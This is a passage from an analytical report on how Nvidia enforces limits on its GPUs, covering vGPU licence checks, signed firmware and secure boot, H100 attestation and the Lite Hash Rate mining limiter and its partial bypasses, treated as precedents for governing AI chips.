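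Through release 9, the software restricted unlicensed machines immediately. According to the manual for that release, it limited them to 3 frames per second and disabled CUDA. This changed with release 11.0 in July 2020. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software R450 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes* list a "licensing grace period for unlicensed GPUs" among the new features, and the release 11 manual describes the same two steps as the release 16 manual.

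Nvidia did not explain the change in the release notes or advertise it. *NVIDIA Puts More Tools in Hands of Artists, Designers and Data Scientists* (Hecht, 2020), which announced the July release, lists many improvements for remote workers and administrators, but not the grace period.

The pandemic is a plausible reason for the change in rules. Under the old rules, if the retailer's licence server had failed overnight, thousands of people at home would have started the morning with unusable desktops. Under the new rules, they would have had 20 minutes of normal performance and then a poor but workable display for a day, giving the IT department time to repair the server. Hecht told ChannelBuzz.ca that remote working was already on Nvidia's roadmap and that COVID had made it more of a priority. Nvidia had also expanded its free vGPU licences to help companies support remote staff, so it was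 not trying to make every unlicensed user pay at the time.

There is also a technical explanation, which would have applied without a pandemic. According to the manual for release 8, if a machine gets its licence late, the user may have to restart any programs that were opened while the GPU was still restricted. A short network delay could therefore disrupt the work of a customer who had paid in full. With a grace period, the programs start on a GPU at full capability, so the delay doesn't affect them.

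The known issues for release 21 include Windows machines that do not acquire a licence, Linux machines whose licensing fails after a driver upgrade, and machines that can't get a licence because of a proxy, a server that relays network traffic. Licence checks fail often enough for honest customers that an immediate penalty would mostly punish them.

The grace period cost Nvidia little, because a company that wants to avoid paying for 6,000 desktops gains nothing from 20 minutes at full speed each morning. Gradual penalties suit a seller whose customers use the product every day and whose main worry is underpayment. They would work much less well for a rule against a single dangerous use, because a day of slow operation, or even a few minutes at full speed, might be enough to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

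### Where only the contract applies

Nvidia's software does not check every licence that customers must buy. For some deployments, the manual for release 20 lists the means of enforcement as "EULA only", meaning the end-user licence agreement. Machines in these deployments don't borrow licences from a server, and customers don't need to set one up. They only promise to have bought enough licences. Nvidia's status command shows these machines as licensed whether or not anyone has paid.

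The software checks licences for vGPUs in the office and workstation tiers. It also checks workstation licences when a company gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine (pass-through) or uses the GPU without virtual machines (bare metal). But if a company uses pass-through or bare metal for vApps, the cheapest tier, only the contract applies. The same is true of RemoteFX, an old Microsoft method of sharing GPUs, under the office tier.

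Some licence requirements are enforced partly by software and partly by contract. When several people use programs on one shared server with a vApps vGPU, the company needs a licence for each of them, but the software checks for only one. With 30 people connected, Nvidia's licence server would check for one $10 licence, and only the contract would require the other 29, which cost $290.

Nvidia has not said why it accepts this. Price is probably part of the reason, because most of what Nvidia enforces only by contract costs $10 per user. Users may also be hard to count. The driver serves one virtual machine, and when 30 people share that machine, the software would need a way to tell them apart across several companies' remote-access products.

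Another reason in pass-through is that Nvidia has almost nothing to withhold. A GPU without a workstation licence offers one low-resolution display, and the vApps tier offers the same. The 2016 manual calls the setting for this mode "Unlicensed (Tesla edition)", while the release 8 manual gives it the name of the vApps product. The release 16 manual describes it as vApps in one place and as the unlicensed state in another. Nvidia apparently began charging for something the card already did, and a technical check would have meant reducing what the card could do without a licence.

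Nvidia seems to have tightened its licence checks where more money is involved. In release 11, a virtual machine with several vGPUs for AI or other computing needed a licence for each, but the software checked for only one, and only the contract required the others. According to Nvidia's current page on AI Enterprise, the software now enforces a licence for every vGPU.

The licence check still covers only shared GPUs. Rafay, which sells infrastructure management software, explains that on bare metal the Nvidia driver runs ordinary CUDA programs without an AI Enterprise licence. Customers need the licence there for Nvidia's packaged AI software and for support. Large AI models are usually trained on whole GPUs, so a company could train one on thousands of H100s without any of them contacting a licence server.

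vGPU licensing is a limited precedent for operating licences because its expiry dates and penalties apply to the software that divides the card, and the card computes normally without that software. Nvidia has run a renewable licence system for many customers for more than a decade, but it has not shown with vGPUs that it can make a chip's operation depend on a licence.

### Why companies pay

Unofficial tools have enabled vGPU on cards that Nvidia does not support, including consumer cards, and other tools have bypassed the licence check. The two limits are separate, so unlocking a card does not remove the need for a licence. In *vGPU Licensing*, a post on the code-sharing site GitLab, a user who reported unlocking vGPU on consumer cards asked what would happen when a free 90-day trial licence ran out.

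Such tools are unsurprising, because the driver checks the licence inside a virtual machine that the customer controls. That virtual machine runs on a server that the customer usually owns or rents, and the licence server may also be the customer's. Of the four layers, this limit is mostly at the driver level, though it also relies on a licence server. The token's signature protects the licence server's address from tampering, but it does not give Nvidia control of the customer's machine.

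There seems to be no public count of companies that use vGPUs without paying. But businesses have several reasons to avoid unlicensed use, and none of them depends on how hard the licence check is to bypass.

The licence is cheap compared with what it supports. At list price, the retailer's 6,000 office desktops would cost $300,000 a year, or less than $1 a week for each employee. Hecht cited interviews by the research firm IDC in which Nvidia customers with 500 to 1,000 users reported saving more than $1 million a year from virtual desktops with GPUs. That figure probably overstates the savings, because those customers had already chosen the product and Nvidia had an incentive to publicise the result. But even a tenth of it would be twice the $50,000 annual cost of 1,000 office licences.

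Updates matter at least as much. Nvidia issued 13 updates to release 11 after the first version, and 12 of them contained security fixes. The vGPU graphics drivers are available only from Nvidia's licensing portal, and customers get new releases, security patches and help from Nvidia's engineers as part of paid support. A company that relied on an unofficial tool could hardly ask Nvidia for help when something broke, and it would have to either check after every update that the tool still worked or skip updates and leave known security holes open on servers that all its staff use.

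Unsupported cards pose the same problem. Nvidia states in its FAQ that it neither supports nor recommends using them for shared desktops in commercial or educational settings. A hobbyist with one home server can accept the risk of losing a weekend if an update breaks the system, but a company with 6,000 staff would lose a day's work from all of them.

These reasons apply only to customers who want a continuing relationship with Nvidia. An organisation that has smuggled in AI chips is not entitled to support, so Nvidia can't threaten to withdraw it, and the organisation may value the chips far above any licence fee. Restraining that kind of owner would require a check that is difficult to defeat, which Nvidia has rarely needed for vGPUs.

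## Signed firmware and security processors on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia can enforce a limit more securely in the GPU's firmware than in the customer's virtual machine, where the vGPU licence check runs. Since 2014, parts of its chips have worked only with firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. Without signed firmware from Nvidia, the open-source driver Nouveau ran several generations of cards at a fraction of their full speed.

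### How a GPU starts up

Besides its arithmetic units, an Nvidia GPU contains small controllers that start the chip, manage its power and handle security. Nvidia calls its long-standing design for these controllers Falcon, short for "fast logic controller".

Nvidia signs firmware files with a private key, and the GPU checks each signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes even one bit of a file, the check fails, and knowing the public key does not help an attacker make a new signature.

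The root of trust, which does the first check, must be something nobody can alter. In a Falcon this is the boot ROM, a small program that Nvidia fixes in read-only memory when it makes the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, code verified by the boot ROM can run in "heavy-secure" mode, with access to nearly everything on the chip. That code can then verify other firmware and start it in "light-secure" mode, which has fewer privileges.

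On the Ampere generation, which includes the GeForce RTX 30 cards, the GPU starts up roughly as follows:

1. After a reset, signed code from the card's own ROM runs in heavy-secure mode and loads firmware onto some of the controllers.
2. The driver on the host computer points a Falcon to a small signed program called Booter.
3. The boot ROM checks Booter's signature and, if it is valid, lets Booter run in heavy-secure mode.
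4. Booter checks the much larger firmware that will manage the GPU, then starts it in light-secure mode.

The host delivers files to the GPU and requests their execution, but it can't give them any privileges. The code in the first step also sets aside a write-protected region of the card's memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, only heavy-secure code can access that region once it exists.

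Courbot (2016), in *core*, a code change that added secure boot to Nouveau, explains that on cards from late 2014 onwards, the trusted loader copies the firmware into a write-protected region before checking its signatures. Nobody on the host can then change the code, which prevents an attacker from passing the check with a genuine file and swapping in another one afterwards.

The GPU also has to stop the host from bypassing the firmware and changing the hardware directly. Drivers control hardware through registers, small storage locations whose values set a fan's speed, for example, or report the chip's status. Nvidia protects some registers with a privilege level. In *nova-core*, a set of changes to a newer open-source driver, Fernandes (2025) includes an example in which one register determines whether the host may read another. Rewriting the driver can't get around this protection, because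 the hardware won't carry out a command to access a register that is closed to the host.

The H100 and later data-centre GPUs start up more simply. Their dedicated security processor, which Nvidia calls the Foundation Security Processor, starts running as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. As the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains, the driver then sends it a single message containing the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which verifies and loads the main management firmware. Because the driver supplies the public key too, the chip must have a way to recognise the key as Nvidia's, or anyone could sign their own firmware and send it with their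 own key.

### Stopping a return to old firmware

A firmware signature remains valid after Nvidia releases a better version. If version 3 has a flaw that lets owners remove a limit, and Nvidia fixes it in version 4, an owner who kept a copy of version 3 still has a file with a genuine signature.

Rollback protection prevents the GPU from accepting older firmware, even if it has a valid signature. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only go up. When the owner installs version 4, the counter rises to 4. If the owner later tries to load version 3, the chip rejects it because the version number is too low. A chip can keep such a counter in fuses.

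The counter protects only cards that have received the update. A card whose counter is still at 2 will accept version 3, so its owner could install the flawed version on purpose. Petrie (2024) proposes licensing AI chips through their firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, and points out that owners of such chips could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely. The same problem arises if version 3 has no flaw but predates a limit that Nvidia added in version 4.

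Nvidia uses rollback protection on its AI chips. Its product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, lists the feature alongside key revocation, a way to make a chip stop trusting a signing key.

### Nouveau and the missing firmware

Nvidia announced its signing requirement to Nouveau's developers in an email on 26 September 2014. Ritger (2014), in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, wrote that certain functions of the new Maxwell chips would be available only to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia. The list of restricted functions was then "pretty small", but Ritger expected it to grow slowly with each generation and suspected that the decision would be unpopular.

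The requirement applied to the second generation of Maxwell, which went on sale that month and included most of the GeForce GTX 900 series. It did not affect cards already in use, because their chips had no such check. In 2018, the older Kepler cards in the GTX 600 and 700 series still worked with Nouveau without closed firmware, according to Phoronix's *The NVIDIA vs. Open-Source Nouveau Linux Driver Benchmarks For Summer 2018* (2018).

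Nouveau's developers had been building their driver since 2007, largely by reverse-engineering Nvidia's hardware. They now needed signed firmware for graphics and for power management, neither of which they could write themselves. Without the graphics firmware, a card could display a picture but could not accelerate 2D, 3D or video. The power-management firmware controlled the fan and was needed to adjust clock speeds efficiently.

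Nvidia released the graphics firmware for the second-generation Maxwell cards in February 2016, seventeen months after the cards launched. *Status Report* (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016) listed the power-management firmware as still missing that September. Nvidia released the graphics firmware for most cards in the next generation, Pascal, about a year after launch, again without power-management firmware.

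Some signed files were publicly accessible, but Nouveau's developers complained in *Nouveau Status update* (2017), slides from the XDC developers' conference, that they had no right to redistribute them. Most people have little use for a driver that requires them to find a firmware file elsewhere, so copyright held Nouveau back even when signed firmware was available.

Nvidia first supplied Nouveau, an independent driver, with a special loader for these Maxwell cards that could load only the graphics firmware. Nvidia could therefore let the driver use one function of a card while keeping another closed.

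The missing firmware mattered because a card starts at low clock speeds and relies on software to raise them. Herbst and colleagues explained that Nouveau could not raise the clocks on these cards without control of the fan. Nouveau's status page describes a workaround for the Maxwell cards, which is to attach a fan that the GPU doesn't control. Locking the fan was enough to keep clock speeds low without locking them directly, because few people will run a card at full speed without reliable cooling.

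Larabel, in *Nouveau Linux 4.8 + Mesa 12.1 vs. NVIDIA*, measured the effect on several cards in 2016. These are the results for the graphics test Unigine Valley, in frames per second:

| Card | Needs signed firmware | Nouveau, start-up clocks | Nouveau, raised clocks | Nvidia's driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 680 | No | 8.9 | 47.5 | 62.8 |
| GTX 760 | No | 8.6 | 14.1 | 54.2 |
| GTX 780 Ti | No | 15.7 | 23.6 | 90.4 |
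| GTX 980 Ti | Yes | 16.3 | Not available | 107.5 |

The GTX 980 Ti was much faster than the older GTX 680 with Nvidia's driver, but only about a third as fast as the GTX 680 with Nouveau, because Nouveau could raise the clocks on the older card but not on the newer one. Nouveau had problems besides signing. Even at raised clocks, the other two cards reached only about a quarter of the speed they had with Nvidia's driver, so a GTX 980 Ti with working clock control might not have done much better.

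These results also matter for the 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centres. In theory, owners could avoid the driver licence by using Nouveau, as a Slashdot commenter pointed out. But when Phoronix tested a GTX 1080 Ti in the summer of 2018, Nouveau still could not raise its clocks. It also could not run ordinary AI software. Corbet (2023) reported in *A Nouveau graphics driver update* that the driver still needed more work before it could support general computing. An AI company that wanted to use its GeForce cards therefore needed Nvidia's driver and had to accept its licence, which the signed firmware made much harder to avoid.

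Nvidia is unlikely to have introduced signing to cripple Nouveau, which was probably just a low priority. Nvidia's own engineers wrote Nouveau's support for secure boot and officially supported the driver on Tegra, Nvidia's line of chips for small devices. In the 2014 email, Ritger offered to work out how Nouveau could obtain and redistribute the firmware, and thought this was mostly a matter of organising releases. However, Nvidia's firmware engineers wrote their code to change in step with Nvidia's own driver, and did not promise that new versions would work with anything older.

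Whatever the reason for the firmware restrictions, they left owners who used Nouveau with "little hope" of clock control on the affected cards, according to the project's old home page. In 2016 Nouveau's developers asked for early access to hardware and firmware, and for the right to distribute the firmware on the day a card launched. They were willing to sign confidentiality agreements that ended on the launch date. They warned that without these changes their community would shrink as the driver became irrelevant to users. In a later set of slides, *nouveau*, Airlie reported that the project had only one full-time developer, that other companies were hiring its people away, and that the lack of clock control made further work hard to justify.

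### The GPU System Processor and the open driver

Nouveau's position improved because Nvidia reorganised its own software. Since the Turing generation in 2018, Nvidia's GPUs have contained a larger controller called the GPU System Processor (GSP), and Nvidia gradually moved work from the driver to firmware on this processor. According to *drm nouveau GSP support for 6.7-rc1* (2023), the request to add GSP support to Linux, the firmware takes over nearly all of starting the GPU and managing its power.

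In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core. Anyone may change and redistribute this code. It supports only Turing and later cards, and at first Nvidia considered it ready for everyday use only on data-centre GPUs. CUDA and the other parts of the driver that applications use directly remained closed.

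The firmware also remained closed and signed. Airlie explains in slides that Nvidia had "moved secrets to GSP", so the remaining kernel code was no longer secret. Because Nvidia had moved these functions from the driver to signed firmware, it could open the driver without giving up much control. By 2024 it was confident enough in the open modules to announce a complete move to them, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Shifts Gears*. Nvidia had hired Ben Skeggs, a lead maintainer of Nouveau, a few months before that report.

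Nvidia also allowed Linux distributors to ship the GSP firmware, and Nouveau could use it. Ekstrand and Herbst (2023) reported in *Nouveau/NVK Update* that Nouveau used the same files as Nvidia's own driver. Corbet reported that these files let open-source drivers run Nvidia's cards at full speed. Linux 6.7 added support for the firmware, enabled by default on Ada (GeForce RTX 40) cards and optional on Turing and Ampere.

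The new arrangement has practical drawbacks. The firmware files are 20 to 30 megabytes each and every device needs two, which is a lot for the small disk partition that Linux boots from. Nvidia doesn't document many of the firmware's functions and may change them between versions. Nouveau's developers therefore chose one version and planned to stay with it as long as possible.

Turing owners waited about five years for clock control in Nouveau. Second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards still lack it because their chips have no GSP to run the new firmware. Nouveau's status table, which is approximate, lists clock control on those generations as work to be done.

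This history shows how much control signing gives a manufacturer over hardware it has already sold. In 2023, Turing cards gained a capability under Nouveau that their hardware had supported since 2018. They had mainly lacked firmware and Nvidia's permission to use it. The GTX 980 Ti never got the equivalent. Nvidia took nothing away from its owners, since the card had never run at full speed under Nouveau, but it kept the card slow simply by deciding not to release a file.

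Nvidia has less power to force a new limit onto a card, since owners can decline updates. But the management firmware comes with the driver, and Nvidia requires all parts of its driver software to come from the same release. Owners who want a newer version of CUDA may therefore have to accept newer firmware. This gives Nvidia influence over an AI company that updates its software regularly, but very little over an owner who is satisfied with their current software.

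### What the H100 added

Firmware signing prevents a GPU's owner from loading modified firmware, but by itself it doesn't let anyone else verify what the GPU is running. The H100, released in late 2022, added a way to prove this remotely.

Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The key and certificate together let a chip prove that it is a particular, genuine H100.

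The GPU uses its identity for attestation, which means producing a signed report of its own state. During start-up it records a measurement, in effect a fingerprint, of each piece of firmware, and it later signs the list. Anyone who receives the report can check Nvidia's certificate, then compare the fingerprints with those of approved versions.

Nvidia's commercial reason for this is confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a computer is processing it. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on an H100 it rents from a cloud company, but doesn't want the company's staff to be able to read them. The hospital's software runs in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the cloud company's software never has. Before sending any records to the GPU, the hospital's software requests an attestation report and checks it. If the report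 shows altered or unknown firmware, the hospital sends nothing. If everything matches, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys, and the records travel between them encrypted.

The H100's protection doesn't include encryption of the GPU's own memory or of the direct NVLink connections between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that this keeps a language model's weights and its users' prompts protected in the processor, on the links and in the GPU's memory.

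Confidential computing is a closer parallel to on-chip governance than most of Nvidia's restrictions, because it serves customers, such as a hospital, that don't trust the cloud company holding the hardware. The cloud company controls the building, the server and the operating system, much as an owner who wanted to break a rule about AI would. CNAS's proposal for verification would also depend on a chip that can report accurately to an outsider while someone else possesses it.

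However, attestation covers much less than CNAS wants to verify. An attestation report describes the software present when the system started, but does not record what a program did afterwards, such as how many calculations went into training a model. Attestation also does not stop a GPU from working. The hospital can respond to a bad report by withholding its data, but an owner training a model on their own data needs nothing from whoever checks the report.

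Data-centre GPUs also have protected settings that can change after sale without new firmware. These settings, called "knobs" in the kernel documentation, include vGPU mode, confidential-computing mode and NVLink configuration. Each has a current value and a stored value that the card applies the next time it starts. A limit imposed through these settings would therefore not have to be permanent, unlike one set in a fuse.

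### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with Nvidia's private key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is free of flaws. If signed firmware mishandles an unusual command, an attacker may be able to take control of it while it runs, after the GPU has verified the signature at start-up, without altering the file or breaking any cryptography.

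The amount of code that has to be correct has grown considerably. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that when Nvidia first published the GSP firmware for Nouveau, the files for three generations of GPUs came to 62 megabytes. Programs of that size almost always contain mistakes. On Ampere cards, at least, the division into modes limits the damage, because this firmware runs in light-secure mode. An attacker who took control of it would still lack the privileges of heavy-secure code, which does a narrower job and should be easier to write correctly.

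Outsiders have trouble checking any of this code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Its researchers had to work out the design by intercepting messages between components and piecing together scattered public information. Secrecy may also slow attackers down, but it means that customers and regulators mostly have to trust Nvidia about the quality of the code. Researchers published weaknesses in Nvidia's GPU security in 2025 and 2026, and the protection on one of its mining cards also failed in 2026.

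Signing also depends on the key staying secret. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal it, or persuade an employee to sign a harmful version of the firmware. Some attacks avoid the firmware by tampering with the hardware, although Petrie expects these might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The difficulty of repeating an attack matters less to someone with a single card than to someone who needs thousands of them to train a large AI model.

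Even flawless signed code enforces only the limits Nvidia writes into it. If Nvidia signs one version with a limit and another without it, both signatures are valid, and only the version counter or some other check can stop an owner from using the second. Nvidia said the mining limiter it introduced in 2021 was protected by a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. The limiter still depended on Nvidia never releasing a signed version without the limit by mistake.

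## The Lite Hash Rate limiter and how it was bypassed

In February 2021 Nvidia announced a GeForce card that would mine Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs, at about half its unrestricted speed. By that summer most new cards in the GeForce RTX 30 series had the same restriction, which Nvidia called Lite Hash Rate (LHR). The limiter combined a check in the driver with signed firmware. Miners had a much stronger reason to bypass it than an office with too few vGPU licences had to bypass licence checks, because every extra hash earned them money.

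### Empty shelves

A miner's income depends on the hash rate, the number of hashes their cards compute per second. The RTX 30 cards, which Nvidia began selling in September 2020, were unusually good for mining. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) listed the RTX 3060 Ti at 60 million hashes per second (MH/s) at 120 watts. The RTX 2080 Ti, from the previous generation, reached 49 MH/s at 240 watts. With cryptocurrency prices at record highs, a single RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day.

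Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, some directly from distributors who could sell them a whole shipment at once. Gamers found empty shelves, and the few cards that reached shops jumped in price. A chip shortage also contributed, but the mining boom was still growing. Ethereum miners' revenue reached a record in April 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021).

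Nvidia announced its response on 18 February. The RTX 3060, due on sale a week later at $329, would come with the limiter. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards without video outputs, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs).

Nvidia did not try to limit the RTX 30 cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress explained that it couldn't, because miners could keep using the existing drivers, which had no limiter.

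### Why Nvidia wanted miners to buy something else

Nvidia said its aim was to get GeForce cards to gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote for the company that it had designed the cards for gamers, who were "clamoring for more". Wuebbling added that CMPs would not reduce the supply of GeForce cards because they used chips that did not meet GeForce specifications.

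This aim also served Nvidia's business interests. Nvidia could sell every GPU it made in early 2021, but Smith and Cutress thought a long shortage could damage its brand and its relationship with ordinary customers. Miners might also stop buying as suddenly as they had started.

Nvidia also had reason to worry about used cards, because after the previous mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold off their GPUs and Nvidia had to compete with its own second-hand products. A card without video outputs is of little use to a gamer, so used mining cards would not compete with new gaming cards in this way. Separate mining cards also let Nvidia charge miners whatever they were willing to pay without raising prices for gamers.

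The plan needed the limiter because the mining cards were not very attractive to miners. The fastest CMP in the first announcement, the 90HX, mined at 86 MH/s and used 320 watts. An unrestricted RTX 3080 mined at 98 MH/s, used 224 watts, and could be resold to gamers. No miner who could get the RTX 3080 at a similar price would choose the CMP. But if a limiter cut the RTX 3080 to 49 MH/s, the 90HX would be much faster.

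Nvidia was therefore restricting both products, not just the cheaper one, each in the function that the other group of customers needed.

A legal case about the previous boom gives some insight into what Nvidia's managers wanted. In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its reports to investors in 2017, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) reports that Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% year on year in one quarter and 25% in the next. Sales staff, especially in China, told the company that miners were driving much of the demand. Nvidia told investors about its sales of special mining cards, but not that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming business.

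The SEC's case concerned what Nvidia had told investors, not its sales to miners or the limiter. The SEC also found that senior managers had wanted to capture demand from miners while shielding the gaming business from it. Nvidia had launched a line of mining cards for that purpose in 2017. It tried again in 2021, this time adding a technical restriction to the gaming cards.

The SEC also found that Nvidia could not track which gaming cards miners bought and had to estimate mining's effect on sales. If miners bought a separate product, Nvidia could count those sales, and investors would have a better idea of how much revenue it might lose when cryptocurrency prices fell.

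### How the driver recognised mining

Nvidia published little about the limiter's design. Wuebbling wrote that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. The RTX 3060's hash rate fell from roughly 40–45 MH/s to 20–25 MH/s. Smith and Cutress did not know whether the driver would lower the card's clock speed or let the calculation use only half the hardware.

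Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because its calculation depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Ethereum's designers chose such a calculation to reduce the advantage of specialised mining chips, so that people could mine with ordinary GPUs. To compute one hash, a card reads about 8 kilobytes, in small pieces, from random places in a dataset that had grown to more than 4 gigabytes by early 2021. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver at most 360 gigabytes per second, enough for about 44 million hashes per second, which matches the card's unrestricted speed.

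A card that mines Ethereum therefore does almost nothing but read random pieces of memory as fast as it can, for hours or days. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, considered this pattern fairly easy to tell apart from games and other computing. Some critics had feared that the limiter would also slow programs that weren't mining, but Smith had not seen that happen on the RTX 3060.

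At first the limiter did not affect other cryptocurrencies, because the driver checked for the way Ethereum mining uses the card, and coins with different algorithms use it differently. Nvidia could leave those coins unrestricted because Ethereum was the main reason miners wanted its cards.

Readers of Smith and Cutress's article argued about whether such a limit could last. One was optimistic because Intel had long prevented owners of its cheaper processors from running them above their rated speed. Another commenter, Billy Tallis, replied that a chip can easily measure its own clock speed, but identifying a program's purpose is an entirely different problem. Tallis thought Nvidia could make a secure lock but would struggle to decide when to apply it, compared the limiter to an antivirus engine inside a graphics driver, and expected it to end badly.

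A third reader answered that miners were less adaptable than virus writers, because everyone on the Ethereum network had to use the same algorithm and changing it could split the currency in two. Miners never did change the algorithm to escape the limiter, but they found ways to run it without triggering the full penalty.

Ethereum mining was thus close to the easiest case for a detector, because it was one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern that miners could not change on their own, whereas someone training an AI model can rewrite the calculation freely.

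### The "secure handshake"

Smith and Cutress warned that miners needed to hack only one version of the driver, which could then run on every RTX 3060. Nvidia had also been shipping a laptop version of the card since late January, and hackers could start from its drivers.

Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo wrote on Twitter on the day of the announcement that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes him describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the card.

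Nvidia did not explain the handshake further. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) described the protection as signature checks on the BIOS and the driver, so owners could not simply delete the limiter from either.

The limiter was therefore mostly in the driver, with signed firmware underneath. This protected against the attack that Smith and Cutress had feared, but not against a driver that Nvidia itself had signed.

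### Nvidia's own mistake

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a driver that disabled much of the limiter.

The driver, version 470.05, was an early release for software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The technology sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase discovered that it let the RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver and confirmed that it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations.

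By then, copies were already elsewhere on the internet, and HotHardware found them with a simple search. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine signature, and with no expiry date it would keep working indefinitely.

One of Smith's readers asked why miners had not just used an older driver from the start. Smith replied that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limiter. Nvidia could not limit its older cards because miners could keep using drivers released before the limiter existed. The RTX 3060 did not have this weakness until Nvidia released a driver that let miners avoid the limiter.

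Unlike businesses that use vGPUs, miners had little need for driver updates, because a driver that could mine at full speed in March 2021 could still do so a year later.

After the mistake, someone with one card in a gaming PC could mine at full speed more easily than a business with many cards. The driver was for Windows, whereas most large mining operations used Linux. Nvidia had also built in other checks that still worked. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, these included checks for cards on a narrow connection to the rest of the computer and for cards without a monitor. Miners often connect many cards to one computer in this way.

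There is no good evidence that Nvidia released the driver on purpose to sell more cards to miners, as some readers suspected. Nvidia would have gained little by doing so, since it could already sell every card it made and the driver mostly helped small miners. The suspicion also fits poorly with Nvidia's decision to change its new cards afterwards.

The failure was in Nvidia's control over what it signed and released. Nobody had hacked the limiter at this point. The signature checks worked as designed, and Nvidia's other drivers still detected mining.

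### New cards that refused old drivers

Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold, so it revised later shipments. On 29 April 2021 it released driver 466.27, which contained an updated limiter. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would work only with this version or a newer one. The faulty driver, 470.05, was older than 466.27 despite its higher number, so it would not work with the revised cards.

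Smith guessed that Nvidia had probably blown one or more fuses in the new chips so that they would accept only a newer BIOS, which would require a newer driver that recognised mining and slowed it down. The BIOS would stop an owner from returning to the old driver, and the fuses would stop a return to the old BIOS. Game consoles use similar protection, and Nvidia had experience with it because it makes the chip in the Nintendo Switch.

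If Smith was right, Nvidia had extended the limiter from the driver down to the chip in under three months. But the limiter still relied on the driver to detect mining. The deeper layers could ensure that a card ran the right driver, but they didn't make that driver better at detecting mining.

The original RTX 3060 cards could still use driver 470.05, and Nvidia told Smith that it would not label the revised cards differently. But at least one manufacturer, Gigabyte, listed its revised cards as "Revision 2.0", according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

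On 18 May Nvidia announced that it would add the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping later that month. These models had first been sold with full mining speed, so Nvidia had manufacturers put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the boxes and in shop listings. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling presented the label as a way to make sure customers knew what they were buying. Smith thought that Nvidia probably also needed it for legal reasons, because the new cards had a limitation that earlier cards of the same name lacked.

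The new LHR cards also required a recent driver. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021) noted that the manufacturer GALAX listed them with new chip numbers, such as GA102-202 for the RTX 3080. This fits Smith's idea that Nvidia had changed something in the chips themselves, although a new number does not prove it. Nvidia again limited only new cards and planned no firmware update to slow existing ones.

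Nvidia never put the limiter on the RTX 3090, which was less popular with miners because, at $1,500, it took longer than the cheaper cards to pay for itself. The company restricted the cards that miners and gamers competed for most directly, much as it had once allowed miners, but not AI companies, to use GeForce cards in data centres.

### Mining software recovers part of the speed

Mining software partly bypassed the limiter on the LHR cards after about eleven weeks. In mid-August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the cards' speed from 50% of the unrestricted rate to 68–70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) reported an early test in which an RTX 3060 Ti rose from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. NiceHash, another maker of mining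 software, announced a similar improvement the same month.

These programs left the limiter on. In the release notes for *NBMiner v39.0*, NebuTech warned that aiming for a higher speed made the card more likely to lock and mine much more slowly. NBMiner seems to have kept the card just below the point where the limiter reacted.

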